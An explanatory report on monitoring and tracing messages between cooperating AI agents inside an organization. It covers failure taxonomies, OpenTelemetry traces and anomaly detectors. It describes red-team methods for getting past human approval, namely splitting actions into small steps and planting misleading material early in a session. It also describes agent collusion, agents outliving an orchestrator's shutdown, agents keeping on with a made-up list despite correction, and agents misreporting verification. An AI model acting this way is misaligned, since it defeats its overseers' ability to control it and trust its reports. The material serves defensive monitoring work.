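# Monitoring the messages between AI agents inside an organization

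## Agents that delegate inside one organization, and what can be recorded

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. The model plans a step, acts (by searching a database or editing a file, for example), observes the result, and uses it to plan the next step. A chatbot that answers one question and stops has no such loop. The model itself produces only text, so an ordinary program turns that text into actions and feeds the results back as new input. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, August 2026) calls this program the harness. The five researchers work at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organization, and wrote the study for the Australian government's industry department. When they write that an agent "plans", they mean that the same output from a person would count as planning, without implying anything about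 understanding or intent.

Every agent acts on the authority of a person or organization, called its principal. Two or more agents whose outputs reach one another form a multi-agent system. They may all be copies of a single design, since each running copy has its own task and its own context (the text the model reads when it produces its next step). Often one agent, the orchestrator, divides up the work. It takes a request from a person, writes a list of smaller tasks, and sends each one to another agent with whatever background it includes. It then reads the replies and either sends out more work or puts together an answer.

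A handoff is the point at which one agent passes a task or a result to another. The receiving agent has only the text of the handoff, its own standing instructions and its tools to work from. If the orchestrator leaves out a fact, the receiving agent may guess it instead of asking.

### How common such systems are

Most organizations do not yet deliberately build systems in which agents delegate to one another. Reid and colleagues consulted people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups that sell agents, and concluded that in mid-2026 "multi-agent coordination by design is rare." Programming is the exception, because commercial coding agents already start worker agents that handle parts of a job in parallel. The paper's acknowledgments name ten people for advice on industry practice, so its conclusion is based more on informed opinion than on a count.

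Existing counts measure slightly different things. *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports an April survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. About 59% used agents at work. About 68% described a setup with a single agent, 17% used several specialized agents, and 16% used agents that overlap or coordinate. These are shares of individuals, many of them software developers, so they don't measure how many companies run on teams of agents.

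*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey, conducted in the second half of 2025, of people who build agents. Of the 67 pilot or production systems whose builders said whom or what they mainly served, 92.5% mainly served people and the rest served other software. Few of these systems therefore took their work mainly from another program, though a service that a person used could still have run on several agents.

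Broader statistics are less useful because they don't separate out agents that work together. The UK's Office for National Statistics found that about 35% of businesses with ten or more employees used some form of AI in June 2026, and 18% used large language models, but its breakdown by technology has no category for agents. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 52% of industry respondents were at least piloting agents, but that figure covers agents of any kind, whether they work alone or together. Overall, it seems that a minority of organizations run several agents together by design, with software teams well ahead of the rest.

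Some organizations have a multi-agent system they didn't design. Reid and colleagues point out that AI assistants working for different employees can interact through the documents, calendars and code those employees share.

### How one agent's output reaches another

Agents influence each other most obviously through direct messages. They also read and write the same files, databases and long-term memory, so a note one agent leaves on Monday can steer another on Thursday with no message between them. Tool results can also carry one agent's output to another, as when an agent searches the company's ticket system and the top hit is a summary that a different agent wrote. The receiving model gets all of this as text in one context, and it may treat another agent's guess much as it treats an entry from the company's accounts.

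Agents can mislead one another through shared files as well as messages. In the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several AI companies share a chat and a file system, OpenAI's o3 model made up a contact list of 93 people in mid-2025. Reid and colleagues report that when o3 told a Claude Sonnet agent to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name. Every agent that later came across the file took it as proof that the list existed, and four agents searched for four days while people kept telling them that there was no list. A monitor that read only the chat would have missed the empty file. Agents also do not always keep to the shared storage that engineers gave them. In 2026, agents at OpenAI built their own message board.

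### An expense claim that four agents pay twice

Suppose a company uses four agents to handle expense claims. An intake agent reads what employees submit. An orchestrator decides which checks a claim needs and assigns them. A records agent can read travel approvals and past claims and write to each claim's shared file. Only the fourth, a payments agent, has permission to send money.

An employee returns from three nights in Lisbon and submits the hotel bill for 640 euros. The company's travel agency has already paid the hotel, and a line near the bottom of the bill records that payment. The intake agent extracts the name, dates, purpose and total, as instructed. The orchestrator's instructions require a manager's approval, so it asks the records agent for one. The records agent looks up the trip, as its own instructions require, and finds that the manager approved the trip in March. It writes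 "approved" in the claim file and returns the same word to the orchestrator, which tells the payments agent that an approved claim for 640 euros is ready. The payments agent has instructions to pay approved claims that come from the orchestrator, so it sends the money.

The company has paid for the same room twice, although no agent broke a rule. The manager typed "approved" to mean that the employee could travel, but the payments agent treated it as confirmation that the company owed 640 euros. At the first handoff, the intake agent left out the one fact that would have stopped the transfer, because nobody had told it to include that fact. A tester who checked each agent alone against its own instructions would have passed all four.

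Reid and colleagues have names for the two conditions at work. Natural-language handoffs let agents pass free text, whose meaning can shift on the way. A task verification gap exists where no agent checks the system's output against the user's overall task. For the first, they recommend structured handoffs, in which agents fill in a fixed form instead of writing a sentence. Had the claim form contained a field for "amount still owed", the intake agent would have had to fill it or leave it visibly blank, and ordinary software could refuse to pay on a blank. (A form is no help with a field that nobody thought to include.)

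The double payment is a mild case of emergent misbehavior, which is harmful or unauthorized conduct that arises from interaction between agents and would not show in tests of each agent alone. Worse cases are easy to construct from the same four parts. For example, the records agent cannot send money, but it can write the word that makes the payments agent send money.

### What a monitor can record

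A monitor may be a person, a set of fixed rules or another language model, and it can use only what has been recorded. The signals below are in rough order from easiest to hardest to obtain. Chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts or answers, and activations are the numbers that the model's network computes internally as it runs.

| Signal | What it would show in the expense claim | Does a company that rents its model normally have it? |
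|---|---|---|
| Message text | The word "approved" on its way from the records agent to the payments agent | Yes |
| Sender and receiver | Which agent asked for the payment | Yes, if each agent has its own identity |
| Timing | Several handoffs within a minute, with no pause for a person | Yes |
| Tool calls | The search for the trip approval, and the bank transfer | Yes |
| Changes to shared stores | Which agent wrote "approved" in the claim file, and when | Yes, if the store keeps a history |
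| Permissions used | The payments agent's use of its right to send money | Yes, if agents do not share a login |
| Chain of thought | Any reasoning in which the payments agent takes "approved" to mean "owed" | Often only a summary, sometimes nothing |
| Activations | The model's internal state as it processes the claim | No |

What a company can record depends on where the software runs. When it rents a model, its harness sends text to the vendor's computers and gets text back. Messages, tool calls and file changes pass through the harness, so whoever runs the harness can log them. Activations exist only on the vendor's machines. The vendor could return the full chain of thought, since it is text, but vendors of closed models commonly return a summary or withhold it.

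Organizations usually rent the model. Pan and colleagues interviewed twenty teams with agents in production or pilot use, and seventeen of them used closed models. Seventeen, not necessarily the same ones, had also written their own software around the model, so they controlled the harness and could record most of what the table lists. When a company buys a finished agent as a service, the supplier may run the harness too, and the customer then has only the records the product exports. A company that runs an openly released model on its own hardware can record everything in the table, including activations, if it has the engineers and the storage.

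Ordinary companies often fail to meet the conditions in the right-hand column. Suppose the records agent and the payments agent both log in to the finance system through one service account. The system's log shows the bank transfer and the account, but not which agent made the transfer. Reid and colleagues therefore want every running copy of an agent to have a persistent identity linked to a named person who is accountable for it. They also suggest logging what each agent inferred from a message alongside the message itself. This would help in the expense claim, where the message reads "approved" at every stage and only the logged inferences would show that its interpretation had changed.

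Chain of thought can supply some of those inferences, although the reasoning a model writes down does not always match the strategy it acts on. Reid and colleagues still rate chain of thought among the best tools for understanding an agent's decisions, partly because a model cannot reach the answer on some tasks without writing certain things out.

Engineers call the linked record of all the steps on one task, across every agent involved, a trace, and standard formats for it exist.

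### Recording, detecting and intervening

Recording means keeping the signals, detecting means noticing from them that something has gone wrong, and intervening means acting on it. A company can easily record without detecting or intervening. In the expense claim, a complete log would contain the hotel bill, the word "approved" and the transfer, but the company would still be 640 euros short until someone compared the transfer with the travel agency's invoices. A fixed rule could make that comparison, and so could an LLM judge, a language model that reads other models' records and flags what looks wrong.

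In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) borrow a distinction from the policing of cartels between monitoring, which is continuous or periodic observation in search of red flags, and auditing, which is a deeper examination after the fact. Electricity regulators, for instance, routinely screen bids and prices for suspicious patterns, and a forensic review follows only when the evidence is strong enough. An audit of the expense claims would eventually find the double payment, but only a monitor that works before the transfer goes out can prevent it.

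Human reviewers are a weak choice for that monitor when volumes are high, because agents produce decisions faster than people can read them. Reid and colleagues describe how repeated requests for approval wear reviewers down until they approve by reflex. They suggest testing for this by planting known errors in the approval queue and counting how many the reviewers catch.

Idowu and colleagues list several ways to restrict an agent after detecting deliberate or learned collusion, including closing its communication channels, cutting its access to shared memory and revoking its tools. The same measures work when an agent has made a mistake. The company could hold the transfer, or take away the payments agent's right to send money until someone has read the bill.

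Delegation makes agents harder to stop. If an operator shuts down an orchestrator that has started other agents, those agents can carry on unless the shutdown signal is passed down to them. If the company withdraws a permission partway through a task, the change has to interrupt agents already at work, so checking permissions only at the start is not enough. Reid and colleagues recommend time limits as a backstop, so that an agent that has lost its supervisor eventually shuts itself off. They also say reviewers must have the authority to stop an agent or roll back its actions, because otherwise a reviewer could see a bad payment go through and be unable to act.

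### Why a single owner matters

All of this assumes that someone can log the agents and stop them. Reid and colleagues use the term "singular governance" for a system in which one organization deploys every agent and sets the rules for all of them. The expense-claim company is an example. In principle, it can log all four agents, compare their records, change their instructions and switch any of them off, but it may never have set up the necessary identities, logs or off switches.

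A company that rents its model from a vendor still belongs in this category. Reid and colleagues say that the company and its vendor jointly deploy one agent, and that the company keeps its authority over the whole system. That is a reasonable view of authority, but the company still lacks access to the model's activations and the missing reasoning text.

An outside agent does change the category, and it can arrive without any decision by the company. If the employee back from Lisbon lets a personal assistant agent fill in the claim, the intake agent receives text from an agent that the company does not run. The company can record the text and refuse it, but cannot see the instructions, tool calls or reasoning behind it, or stop the agent that sent it. Where organizations have agreed on common rules, which Reid and colleagues call federated governance, those rules may provide for shared logs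 or controls. On the open internet, there may be no such rules, logs or controls.

The same boundary can exist inside a company. Reid and colleagues allow a division or even a single team to count as an "organisation" if it governs its own agents. For example, finance might run the payments agent and human resources the records agent, with neither department able to read the other's logs. The company would then own every agent that handles an expense claim, but nobody there could trace the claim from the hotel bill to the bank payment.

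## The Berkeley study of failed multi-agent runs, and other failure taxonomies

The expense claim is made up, so it cannot show how often agents' handoffs go wrong. The largest attempt to count such failures is *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, which Cemri and Pan (2025) wrote with colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, and the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. They collected traces of agent teams working on benchmark tasks and sorted the failures into 14 modes, which they call the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). The percentages changed as they revised the paper during 2025, and those given here are from the latest version unless otherwise noted.

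### How the researchers labeled the runs

Expert annotators read 150 traces without a preset list of failures and wrote down whatever went wrong in each. They grouped their notes into kinds of failure, continuing until further traces revealed no new kinds. The traces came from five frameworks, which are software packages for setting up a team of agents. One of them, ChatDev, imitates a small software company. One agent plays the chief executive, others play the programmer and the reviewer, and together they write the program the user requests.

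Labels like these are useful only if two people who read the same trace choose the same ones. To test that, annotators labeled the same traces independently, compared their results, rewrote the vague definitions and tried again on new traces. They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa (κ), which discounts the agreement that two people would reach by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

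The annotators reached a κ of 0.88, where 0 means they agreed no more often than by chance and 1 means they agreed every time. That is high, but they had just spent hours settling the definitions together. On two frameworks that were not used to build the taxonomy, κ was 0.79.

A single trace can run to thousands of lines, so reading them all by hand was impractical. For the full dataset of 1,642 traces from seven frameworks, the researchers used OpenAI's o1 model as an LLM judge and gave it the definitions and some labeled examples. Its labels matched the human ones 94% of the time, with a κ of 0.77. The κ is lower because it corrects for chance agreement, which the two figures imply was about 74%. Chance agreement was high because most of the 14 modes are absent from any given trace, so even a careless judge would usually be right to answer "no".

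Other measures better show how well such a judge would work as a monitor. It found 77% of the failures that people had marked, and people had not marked about one in six of the failures it flagged. The shares below therefore include the judge's errors, and a difference of a percentage point between two rare failure modes probably means nothing.

### What went wrong most often

Cemri and Pan group the modes into three categories. System design issues, which concern the roles, task descriptions and stopping rules that developers set, account for 44.2% of the failure labels. Inter-agent misalignment, or breakdowns in communication and coordination while the agents work, accounts for 32.3%. Task verification, which covers failures to check the result properly, accounts for the remaining 23.5%. An earlier version of the paper ranked the categories in the same order but gave 41.77%, 36.94% and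 21.30%, and *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) still repeats those figures.

The seven most frequent modes cover more than three quarters of the labels. Some of the examples below come from the study and some from later work that used the same taxonomy.

| Failure mode | Share of labels | Example | What a monitor would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step repetition | 15.7% | An agent runs the same database query again and again | The log of tool calls |
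| Reasoning–action mismatch | 13.2% | An agent works out the right command, then runs a different one | Chain of thought and tool calls |
| Unaware of termination conditions | 12.4% | Two agents solve a math problem and carry on discussing it | Messages and the stopping rule |
| Disobeying the task specification | 11.8% | The user wants a chess game that accepts standard notation, and the agents build one that accepts coordinates | The user's request |
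| Incorrect verification | 9.1% | An agent declares an outage fixed while the alarm is still on | Independent access to the facts |
| No or incomplete verification | 8.2% | A reviewer confirms that the chess program compiles but never tests it against the rules of chess | A record of the checks, and knowledge of which ones the task requires |
| Task derailment | 7.4% | After a minor error, an agent drops the outage and starts debugging its own scripts | The user's request |

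These percentages are shares of all the labels, and one run can have several. They show how often each kind of failure occurred but don't account for its severity. Cemri and Pan would classify the intake agent's omission in the expense claim as information withholding, which makes up only 0.85% of their labels. One of their examples comes from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. An agent in charge of the phone app had information that the login required a phone number but didn't pass it to its supervisor agent, which kept trying an email address. The result was some failed logins. The same kind of omission cost the expense-claim company 640 euros, and in a hospital it could do much more harm.

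### What shows up in the traffic

Simple rules can detect some of the modes without any understanding of the task. A program can count identical tool calls, detect that two agents are still exchanging messages after one has announced the answer, or flag a conversation that has started over. Step repetition, missed stopping points and conversation resets together make up about 30% of the labels. A company could look for all three in logs it probably already has.

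The other failures take more information to detect. A monitor needs the user's original request to see that an agent built the wrong kind of chess game, and that request may never appear in the messages between the programmer and the reviewer. It can catch information withholding only by comparing what an agent read with what it passed on. It can do this for the expense claim if the log contains both the hotel bill and the intake agent's message. Reasoning–action mismatch is harder to detect for any company that gets only a summary of the chain of thought.

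Wrong verification is even harder to detect, because a good check and a bad one can produce the same message in the trace saying that the work passed. A monitor has to redo the check or consult something outside the conversation, such as the bank's records. An LLM judge can do part of this, but Reid and colleagues warn that a judge whose errors resemble those of the agents it grades may accept the same wrong answer. *LumiMAS* (2025) presents a framework for monitoring multi-agent systems in real time. It mostly covers failures from MAST's first two categories and leaves explicit checks on verification for future work.

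### The attempted repairs

Cemri and Pan tried to fix two of the systems without changing the underlying model. With ChatDev, they first rewrote the role descriptions so that agents in senior roles had the final say. The share of programs that worked rose from 25.0% to 34.4%. They then replaced the single pass through a fixed sequence of stages with a loop, in which the agents kept revising until the agent playing the chief technology officer confirmed that they had dealt with every review comment, up to a maximum number of rounds. With this version, 40.6% of the programs worked.

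The test had only 32 programming tasks, so those percentages correspond to 8, 11 and 13 working programs. Five more working programs is a real improvement, but the gain could easily be larger or smaller on a different set of tasks, and 19 of the 32 programs still failed. On HumanEval, a standard set of short coding problems that ChatDev already handled well, the two changes raised the score from 89.6% to 90.3% and 91.5%.

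The second system was AG2, in which agents discuss grade-school math problems. With GPT-4, a clearer prompt with a section on verification raised accuracy from about 85% to 90%. Splitting the work among a solver, a coder and a verifier, with only the verifier allowed to end the discussion, gave 85.5%, which the researchers could not distinguish from no effect. With GPT-4o, each change brought accuracy to about 89%. Copying a repair from one system to another is therefore risky, since the restructured team helped GPT-4o but had no measurable effect with GPT-4.

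### Newer models, and the lack of production data

The study used models that are now several generations old, including GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3 models, Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama. They worked on programming exercises, math problems and other benchmark tasks, although the news site Forkast described the dataset as "production failure traces". Forkast also reported that 79% of the failures were problems of specification and coordination. That figure is the sum of two categories in the earlier version of the paper, while Forkast's percentages for individual failure modes come from the later version.

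The most detailed follow-up on newer models is *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026), which shares some researchers with the original study. It applied MAST to 310 traces from ITBench, a benchmark in which agents diagnose faults in computer systems. The results differed greatly by model. Failed runs averaged 2.6 different failure modes with Google's Gemini-3-Flash, 4.7 with Kimi-K2 and 5.3 with GPT-OSS-120B. The GPT-OSS model lost track of earlier conversation in 24% of its traces and Gemini in none. Reasoning–action mismatch appeared in 94% of the GPT-OSS traces and 31% of the Gemini traces. A company that based its monitoring priorities on the failure shares reported in 2025 could therefore be watching for the wrong failures.

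Sebin and colleagues also compared successful runs with failed ones, which is more useful to a monitor than a count of failures alone. Step repetition, the most common failure mode in the 2025 data, appeared in over 90% of Kimi-K2's successful runs, so an alarm triggered by every repeated step would have gone off in nearly all of them. Repetition makes sense in fault-finding, where an engineer also checks the same reading several times to see whether a repair has worked. Stopping too early, failing to recognize when to stop and losing the conversation history were much better signs that a run would fail.

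Their treatment of incorrect verification is less clear. They call it the strongest predictor of failure across all three models, but also list it among the flaws from which a system can recover, noting that the agent did at least check, though poorly. Reasoning–action mismatch is also classed as both fatal and harmless. This classification is probably best read as a first attempt.

Sebin and colleagues describe the traces in this study as the work of "an SRE agent" that interacts with its tools (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the job of keeping online services running). This suggests that a single agent can produce reasoning–action mismatch, even though MAST lists it under inter-agent misalignment. Repetition and lost conversation history don't require a second agent either. Much of what MAST counts is ordinary unreliability in agents that work in a team, and a good test of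 each agent alone could have found it. The share that is emergent misbehavior is smaller than the category names suggest, though nobody has measured it.

Other work from 2026 uses the taxonomy but doesn't settle how common each failure is. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) applies the 14 modes to teams that learn their own pattern of collaboration, using the open models GPT-oss-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compares three failed group forecasts with MAST's categories. Two fit a category. In one, criticism from the other agents suppressed a correct minority view, and in the other, later agents turned thin evidence into a confident probability without checking it. The third, in which agents settled on a midpoint between their estimates, fit no single mode well. MAST has no entry for false consensus,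 where agents reach a stable agreement on something untrue.

Production data would settle more, but companies publish little of it. Reid and colleagues note that public incident databases record only harms that have become public, so they miss the less visible failures that companies find internally. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* mentions a catalog of 63 production incidents, but in most of them agents looped, retried without limit or overspent their budgets, which is easy to document because it shows up on a bill.

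### Agents that pass alone and fail together

Each of the four expense-claim agents would have passed a test on its own. Reid and colleagues call this an agent-system evaluation gap and add that some failures appear only after several rounds of interaction. A test that asks each agent one question and grades the answer would miss them. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) makes the same case from older research on accidents in which every part of a system worked as designed, but the interaction between the parts' controllers caused the harm. It adds that someone who can act on such effects has to learn about them.

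Cemri and Pan's repairs to ChatDev offer some support for the claim. The underlying model was the same before and after the changes, so the additional working programs came from how the developers had arranged the agents. This evidence is indirect, because the researchers did not first establish that each agent was sound and then observe the team fail, as a clean test would require.

Microsoft's red team, staff who attack the company's own products to find weaknesses, spent a year testing deployed systems with agents. *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (Microsoft, 2026) reports that getting around human approval was the weakness the team exploited most consistently. One method was to split a harmful action into steps so small that none of them clearly needed a review. The team also planted misleading material early in a session, which influenced the agent's later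 decisions without setting off a safety control at any single step. Detecting this requires analyzing the whole session, which most of the systems did not do. The announcement gives no counts, so the exact proportion is unclear.

As a remedy, Reid and colleagues propose running the agents together in a sandbox, a closed copy of the working environment. They suggest starting with a few agents and limited tools, then deliberately adding faults, such as a corrupted intermediate result, a delayed reply or two tools that contradict each other. For the expense system, someone would have to submit a hotel bill that the travel agency had already paid and see whether it was paid again. That test is easy to run once somebody has thought of it, but covering everything else takes a lot of work, because the number of possible situations grows very quickly with each added agent and the same starting point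 can lead to a different outcome on the next run.

### Taxonomies built for other purposes

MAST classifies the reasons agents fail to finish a task. Reid and colleagues instead list the failures that an organization should control, sorted by who is in a position to act. Their list for one organization's agents includes failures of the organization itself, such as reviewers who cannot keep up or logs that don't show which agent caused the damage.

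In December 2025, OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, released a top ten list of risks for applications built on agents (OWASP, 2025). More than 100 experts contributed. Two entries concern traffic between agents. Insecure inter-agent communication (ASI07) covers forged or altered messages, for instance when an agent accepts a message without checking who sent it. Cascading failures (ASI08) are errors that spread from one agent through connected ones. SC Media reports that the list gives symptoms to look for, including rapid spread and feedback loops that repeatedly trigger the same unsafe action. A good message log should show both.

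The evidence for the ten entries is uneven. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduces them as risks that early adopters have already experienced, but it names an actual incident or exploit for only six. It names none for insecure communication or cascading failures, the two entries most relevant to monitoring messages between agents, though such incidents may well exist.

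Microsoft published the first version of its taxonomy in April 2025, based largely on interviews and threat modeling, and added seven entries in 2026 after a year of red teaming. The taxonomy focuses on what an attacker can do.

The table compares where each list puts three failures. An error cascade happens when one agent's mistake spreads through others that accept it as input. Collusion happens when some agents coordinate for an advantage that their principal did not intend. Privilege laundering happens when a requester gets a more privileged agent to do something the requester was not permitted to do alone. Microsoft's row covers the entries named in its 2026 announcement.

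| Taxonomy | Error cascades | Collusion | Privilege laundering | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAST (Cemri and Pan) | No entry, though poor verification lets errors through | None | None | Attackers, permissions, size of the harm |
| Reid and colleagues | Cascading reliability failures | Only among agents of different organizations | Confused deputy failure | Measured frequencies, collusion under one owner |
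| OWASP | Cascading failures (ASI08) | Rogue agents (ASI10) | Identity and privilege abuse (ASI03) | Measured frequencies, everyday misunderstandings |
| Microsoft | None | None | Inter-agent trust escalation | Measured frequencies, honest mistakes with no attacker |

Entries in the same column can differ in scope. Microsoft's trust escalation requires a compromised agent that lies about its identity or permissions. The confused deputy failure that Reid and colleagues describe requires only that an agent treat another agent's request as authorized, so it can happen without a lie or an attacker. A company that used only Microsoft's definition could check every agent's identity and still miss an honest agent that asks for something it should not have.

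The diagnosis of the double payment for the Lisbon hotel depends on which list an investigator uses. With MAST, an investigator would record information withholding and missing verification, which is close to the diagnosis from Reid and colleagues' list. A security team using OWASP's list might file the payment under cascading failures, or might decide that it was not a security matter. None of the entries in Microsoft's announcement fits, because there was no attack.

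Collusion gets the least attention. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, mentions it in its guide to OWASP's list as one of several things that rogue agents, which it describes as compromised or malicious, may do. Reid and colleagues discuss collusion at length, but only between agents that serve different organizations with competing interests, such as sellers in a marketplace. They say their list is selective, so leaving out collusion among a single owner's agents is not a claim that it cannot happen. Still, a company that based its monitoring on any of these four lists would have little reason to check whether its own agents were working together against the purpose it gave them.

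MAST also does not fully cover agents with different owners. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) compares MAST with a new taxonomy for agents that have separate principals and keep their information private. Some of the new failure modes have no counterpart in MAST because they occur only when agents answer to different people. Three of MAST's modes, including step repetition, are absent from the new taxonomy because they apply only to agents that share a process. This gap could matter inside one company too if each department runs its own agents.

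## Tracing a delegated task and finding the agent at fault

To learn why the company paid for the Lisbon hotel twice, an investigator has to work out what four agents did and in what order. Each agent may keep its own log, which also contains the day's other claims. Tracing avoids most of this work by attaching the same label to every step of a task as it happens. Engineers developed it for websites, where one click can set off requests to dozens of programs, and now use it for agents too.

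The main open standard is OpenTelemetry. Its semantic conventions are agreed names for what software records, so that a log entry means the same thing in different companies' products. A working group has been writing conventions for generative AI since early 2024, according to *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild* (Groves, 2026). Groves is an engineer at Datadog, which sells monitoring software.

### How a trace holds together

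A span records one operation, such as a call to an agent or a database search. It includes a name, start and end times, any error, and the identifier of its parent, the operation that started it. A trace is all the spans with the same trace identifier, and the parent links arrange them as a tree.

When the orchestrator calls the payments agent, the orchestrator's software must attach two identifiers to the request, one for the whole trace and one for the orchestrator's current span. The payments agent's software copies the trace identifier into every span it records and enters the orchestrator's span as the parent. Web programs usually pass these identifiers in a standard format called W3C Trace Context. The language models aren't involved, because the identifiers are sent alongside the message rather than in its text.

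OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* names a call to an agent `invoke_agent` and a tool call `execute_tool`. Newer versions add `invoke_workflow` for a whole job. The expense claim might produce the trace below, which omits the spans a full trace would have for each call to a language model.

| Span | Parent | Operation | Seconds | Text, if the company records it |
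|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | `invoke_workflow` expense claim | 0–41 | The full hotel bill |
| B | A | `invoke_agent` intake | 0–8 | "Lisbon, three nights, 640 euros" |
| C | A | `invoke_agent` orchestrator | 9–41 | The list of checks for this claim |
| D | C | `invoke_agent` records | 12–25 | "Did a manager approve?" and "approved" |
| E | D | `execute_tool` find trip | 14–16 | The manager's approval from March |
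| F | D | `execute_tool` write claim file | 22–23 | "approved" |
| G | C | `invoke_agent` payments | 28–40 | "Approved claim, 640 euros" |
| H | G | `execute_tool` send payment | 36–38 | 640 euros |

An investigator can start at the payment (H) and work upward. The payments agent acted on a message from the orchestrator, which had asked only whether a manager approved. The investigator can then compare the bill in A with the summary in B and find the missing line about the travel agency.

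By default, though, the last column would be empty. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, tracing software should not capture instructions, messages or model outputs unless the company opts in. The inputs and results of tool calls are also optional, so the default trace would omit the 640 euros. It would show the same thing as the trace of a correct payment: eight operations that finished in the usual order without an error.

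### Where the trail breaks

Suppose the orchestrator places its payment jobs in a queue, and the queue software discards the identifiers. Span G then has no parent and starts a new trace. The company has one trace that ends with "approved" and another that begins with a request to pay 640 euros, and neither refers to the other. An investigator could match them by claim number if somebody recorded it. Matching them by time works badly when hundreds of claims are in the queue.

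Groves warns that the whole chain breaks if a single layer of software ignores the standard. Some of the tracing libraries in his review replaced the standard names with their own, and one used the right names but sent every number as text. Such mismatches can appear on a dashboard as zeros, with no error message, so an engineer may mistake a broken connection for low activity.

A shared file can break the trail even when every program follows the standard. Suppose the payments agent gets no message, but reads the claim files each night and pays any claim marked "approved". The first trace ends when the records agent writes that word, and a separate trace begins when the payments agent reads it. No parent link joins them, because a parent link records which operation started which, and the records agent didn't start the nightly run. OpenTelemetry can link spans in separate traces, but the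 records agent's software would have to save its span's identifiers in the file, which few spreadsheets have a column for, and the payments agent's software would have to look for them.

A complete trace has the same limitation. The link from the orchestrator to the payments agent shows which agent made the call, but not which information the payment depended on. Following a claim from one agent to the next requires additional tools.

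### An unfinished standard

None of the conventions for agents is stable, according to the latest accounts, from the autumn of 2026. In April, OpenTelemetry labeled all its agent operations "Development". The only stable attributes on an agent span were general ones that any web program might record, such as server address and error type. In May there was still no public timeline for finishing the work, according to the database company Greptime (2026). The project moved the AI conventions to a separate repository in June. Wang (2026) reported in October, in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, that this repository had no official release as of August 21.

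Companies already use the conventions, and agent frameworks from Microsoft and Amazon produce spans in this format without an add-on. But the names can still change. Version 1.37, for example, replaced the attribute `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. An alarm that relied on the old name would have stopped working for any agent whose software adopted the new one. Older software is supposed to keep the old names until its user switches, so two agents in the same company may record the same event under different names.

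### Comparing many requests with a baseline

A trace is most useful once somebody knows which claim to check. *AGENTSEC06-BP04 Monitor and detect coordination anomalies*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, covers the earlier stage, when nobody has noticed a problem. It recommends measuring how agents interact during normal operation and raising an alarm when the pattern changes.

The measurements include the rate of messages between agents, how often each workflow runs, response times, the error rate for each pair of agents, and changes in who communicates with whom. In the expense system, the orchestrator might normally send the records agent one question per claim, so forty questions about one claim would suggest a loop. A message sent directly from the records agent to the payments agent would be a new path and worth checking even if its text seemed harmless. Delegation depth,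 the number of handoffs between the original request and an action, is not on AWS's list, but a company can count it from the parent links. If payments normally happen after two handoffs and one happens after six, some agent has probably passed on work it was meant to do itself.

None of these measurements would catch the double payment, because it involved the usual agents, number of messages and path. Any fault that was present when the company collected the baseline will also look normal, as would happen if the intake agent had always omitted prior payments. Baselines are better for detecting loops, sudden changes and agents that contact one another when they shouldn't.

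AWS also advises companies to write down in advance how staff should investigate an alarm and whom they should call.

### False alarms when misbehavior is rare

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if the thing it looks for is rare. Let *r* be the share of tasks that involve misbehavior, *d* the share of those tasks that the detector catches, and *f* the share of normal tasks that it flags by mistake. The probability that an alarm is real is then

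P(misbehavior | alarm) = (d × r) / (d × r + f × (1 − r))

Suppose the company handles 100,000 claims a month and agents misbehave in ten of them. The detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the other claims. It raises 9 real alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so less than 1% of its alarms are real. At ten minutes per alarm, checking them all would take about 168 hours a month, roughly a full-time job.

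Catching more of the bad claims barely helps, because a detector that caught all ten would still raise 1,000 false alarms. Lowering the false alarm rate helps much more. The rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.009%, or one in 11,000 normal claims, for half of the alarms to be real.

Checking messages one at a time raises the false alarm rate for whole claims. If a claim involves ten messages and the detector wrongly flags 1% of normal messages, it will flag almost 10% of normal claims, assuming its errors are independent.

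A second check on the flagged claims is often the cheapest remedy. If it is as accurate as the first and makes unrelated mistakes, about 8 real alarms and 10 false ones remain, which someone could review in a morning. But the assumption of unrelated mistakes is strong. Two copies of the same LLM judge would probably make mistakes on the same unusual claims, so most of the false alarms would remain.

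### Detectors that use a graph of the agents

*SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a monitor built by researchers at Visa and George Mason University, compares expected and observed paths and also reads the messages. It represents each agent and tool as a point on a graph, and messages and tool calls as the lines between them. One version of the graph contains every interaction that the agent system's design allows, and another grows as the agents work. A language model compares the two, looks for suspicious points, lines and longer paths, and can raise an alert or rewrite a message.

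The reason to use a graph is to trace the longer paths. One agent may read a file and another may send an email as part of their normal work, but a path from a confidential file through three agents to an outside address is a leak.

He and colleagues tested the system on an email assistant and on Magentic-One, Microsoft's general-purpose team of agents. They report that it detected unauthorized tool use, manipulated prompts and collusion between agents. These were case studies, and larger tests were left for future work, so they can't establish how often the monitor would miss an attack or interrupt normal work. The last calculation shows how much the rate of interruptions matters. They also assume that attackers can't compromise the monitor, although it is a language model that reads text attackers may have written.

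### How often a model finds the right agent and step

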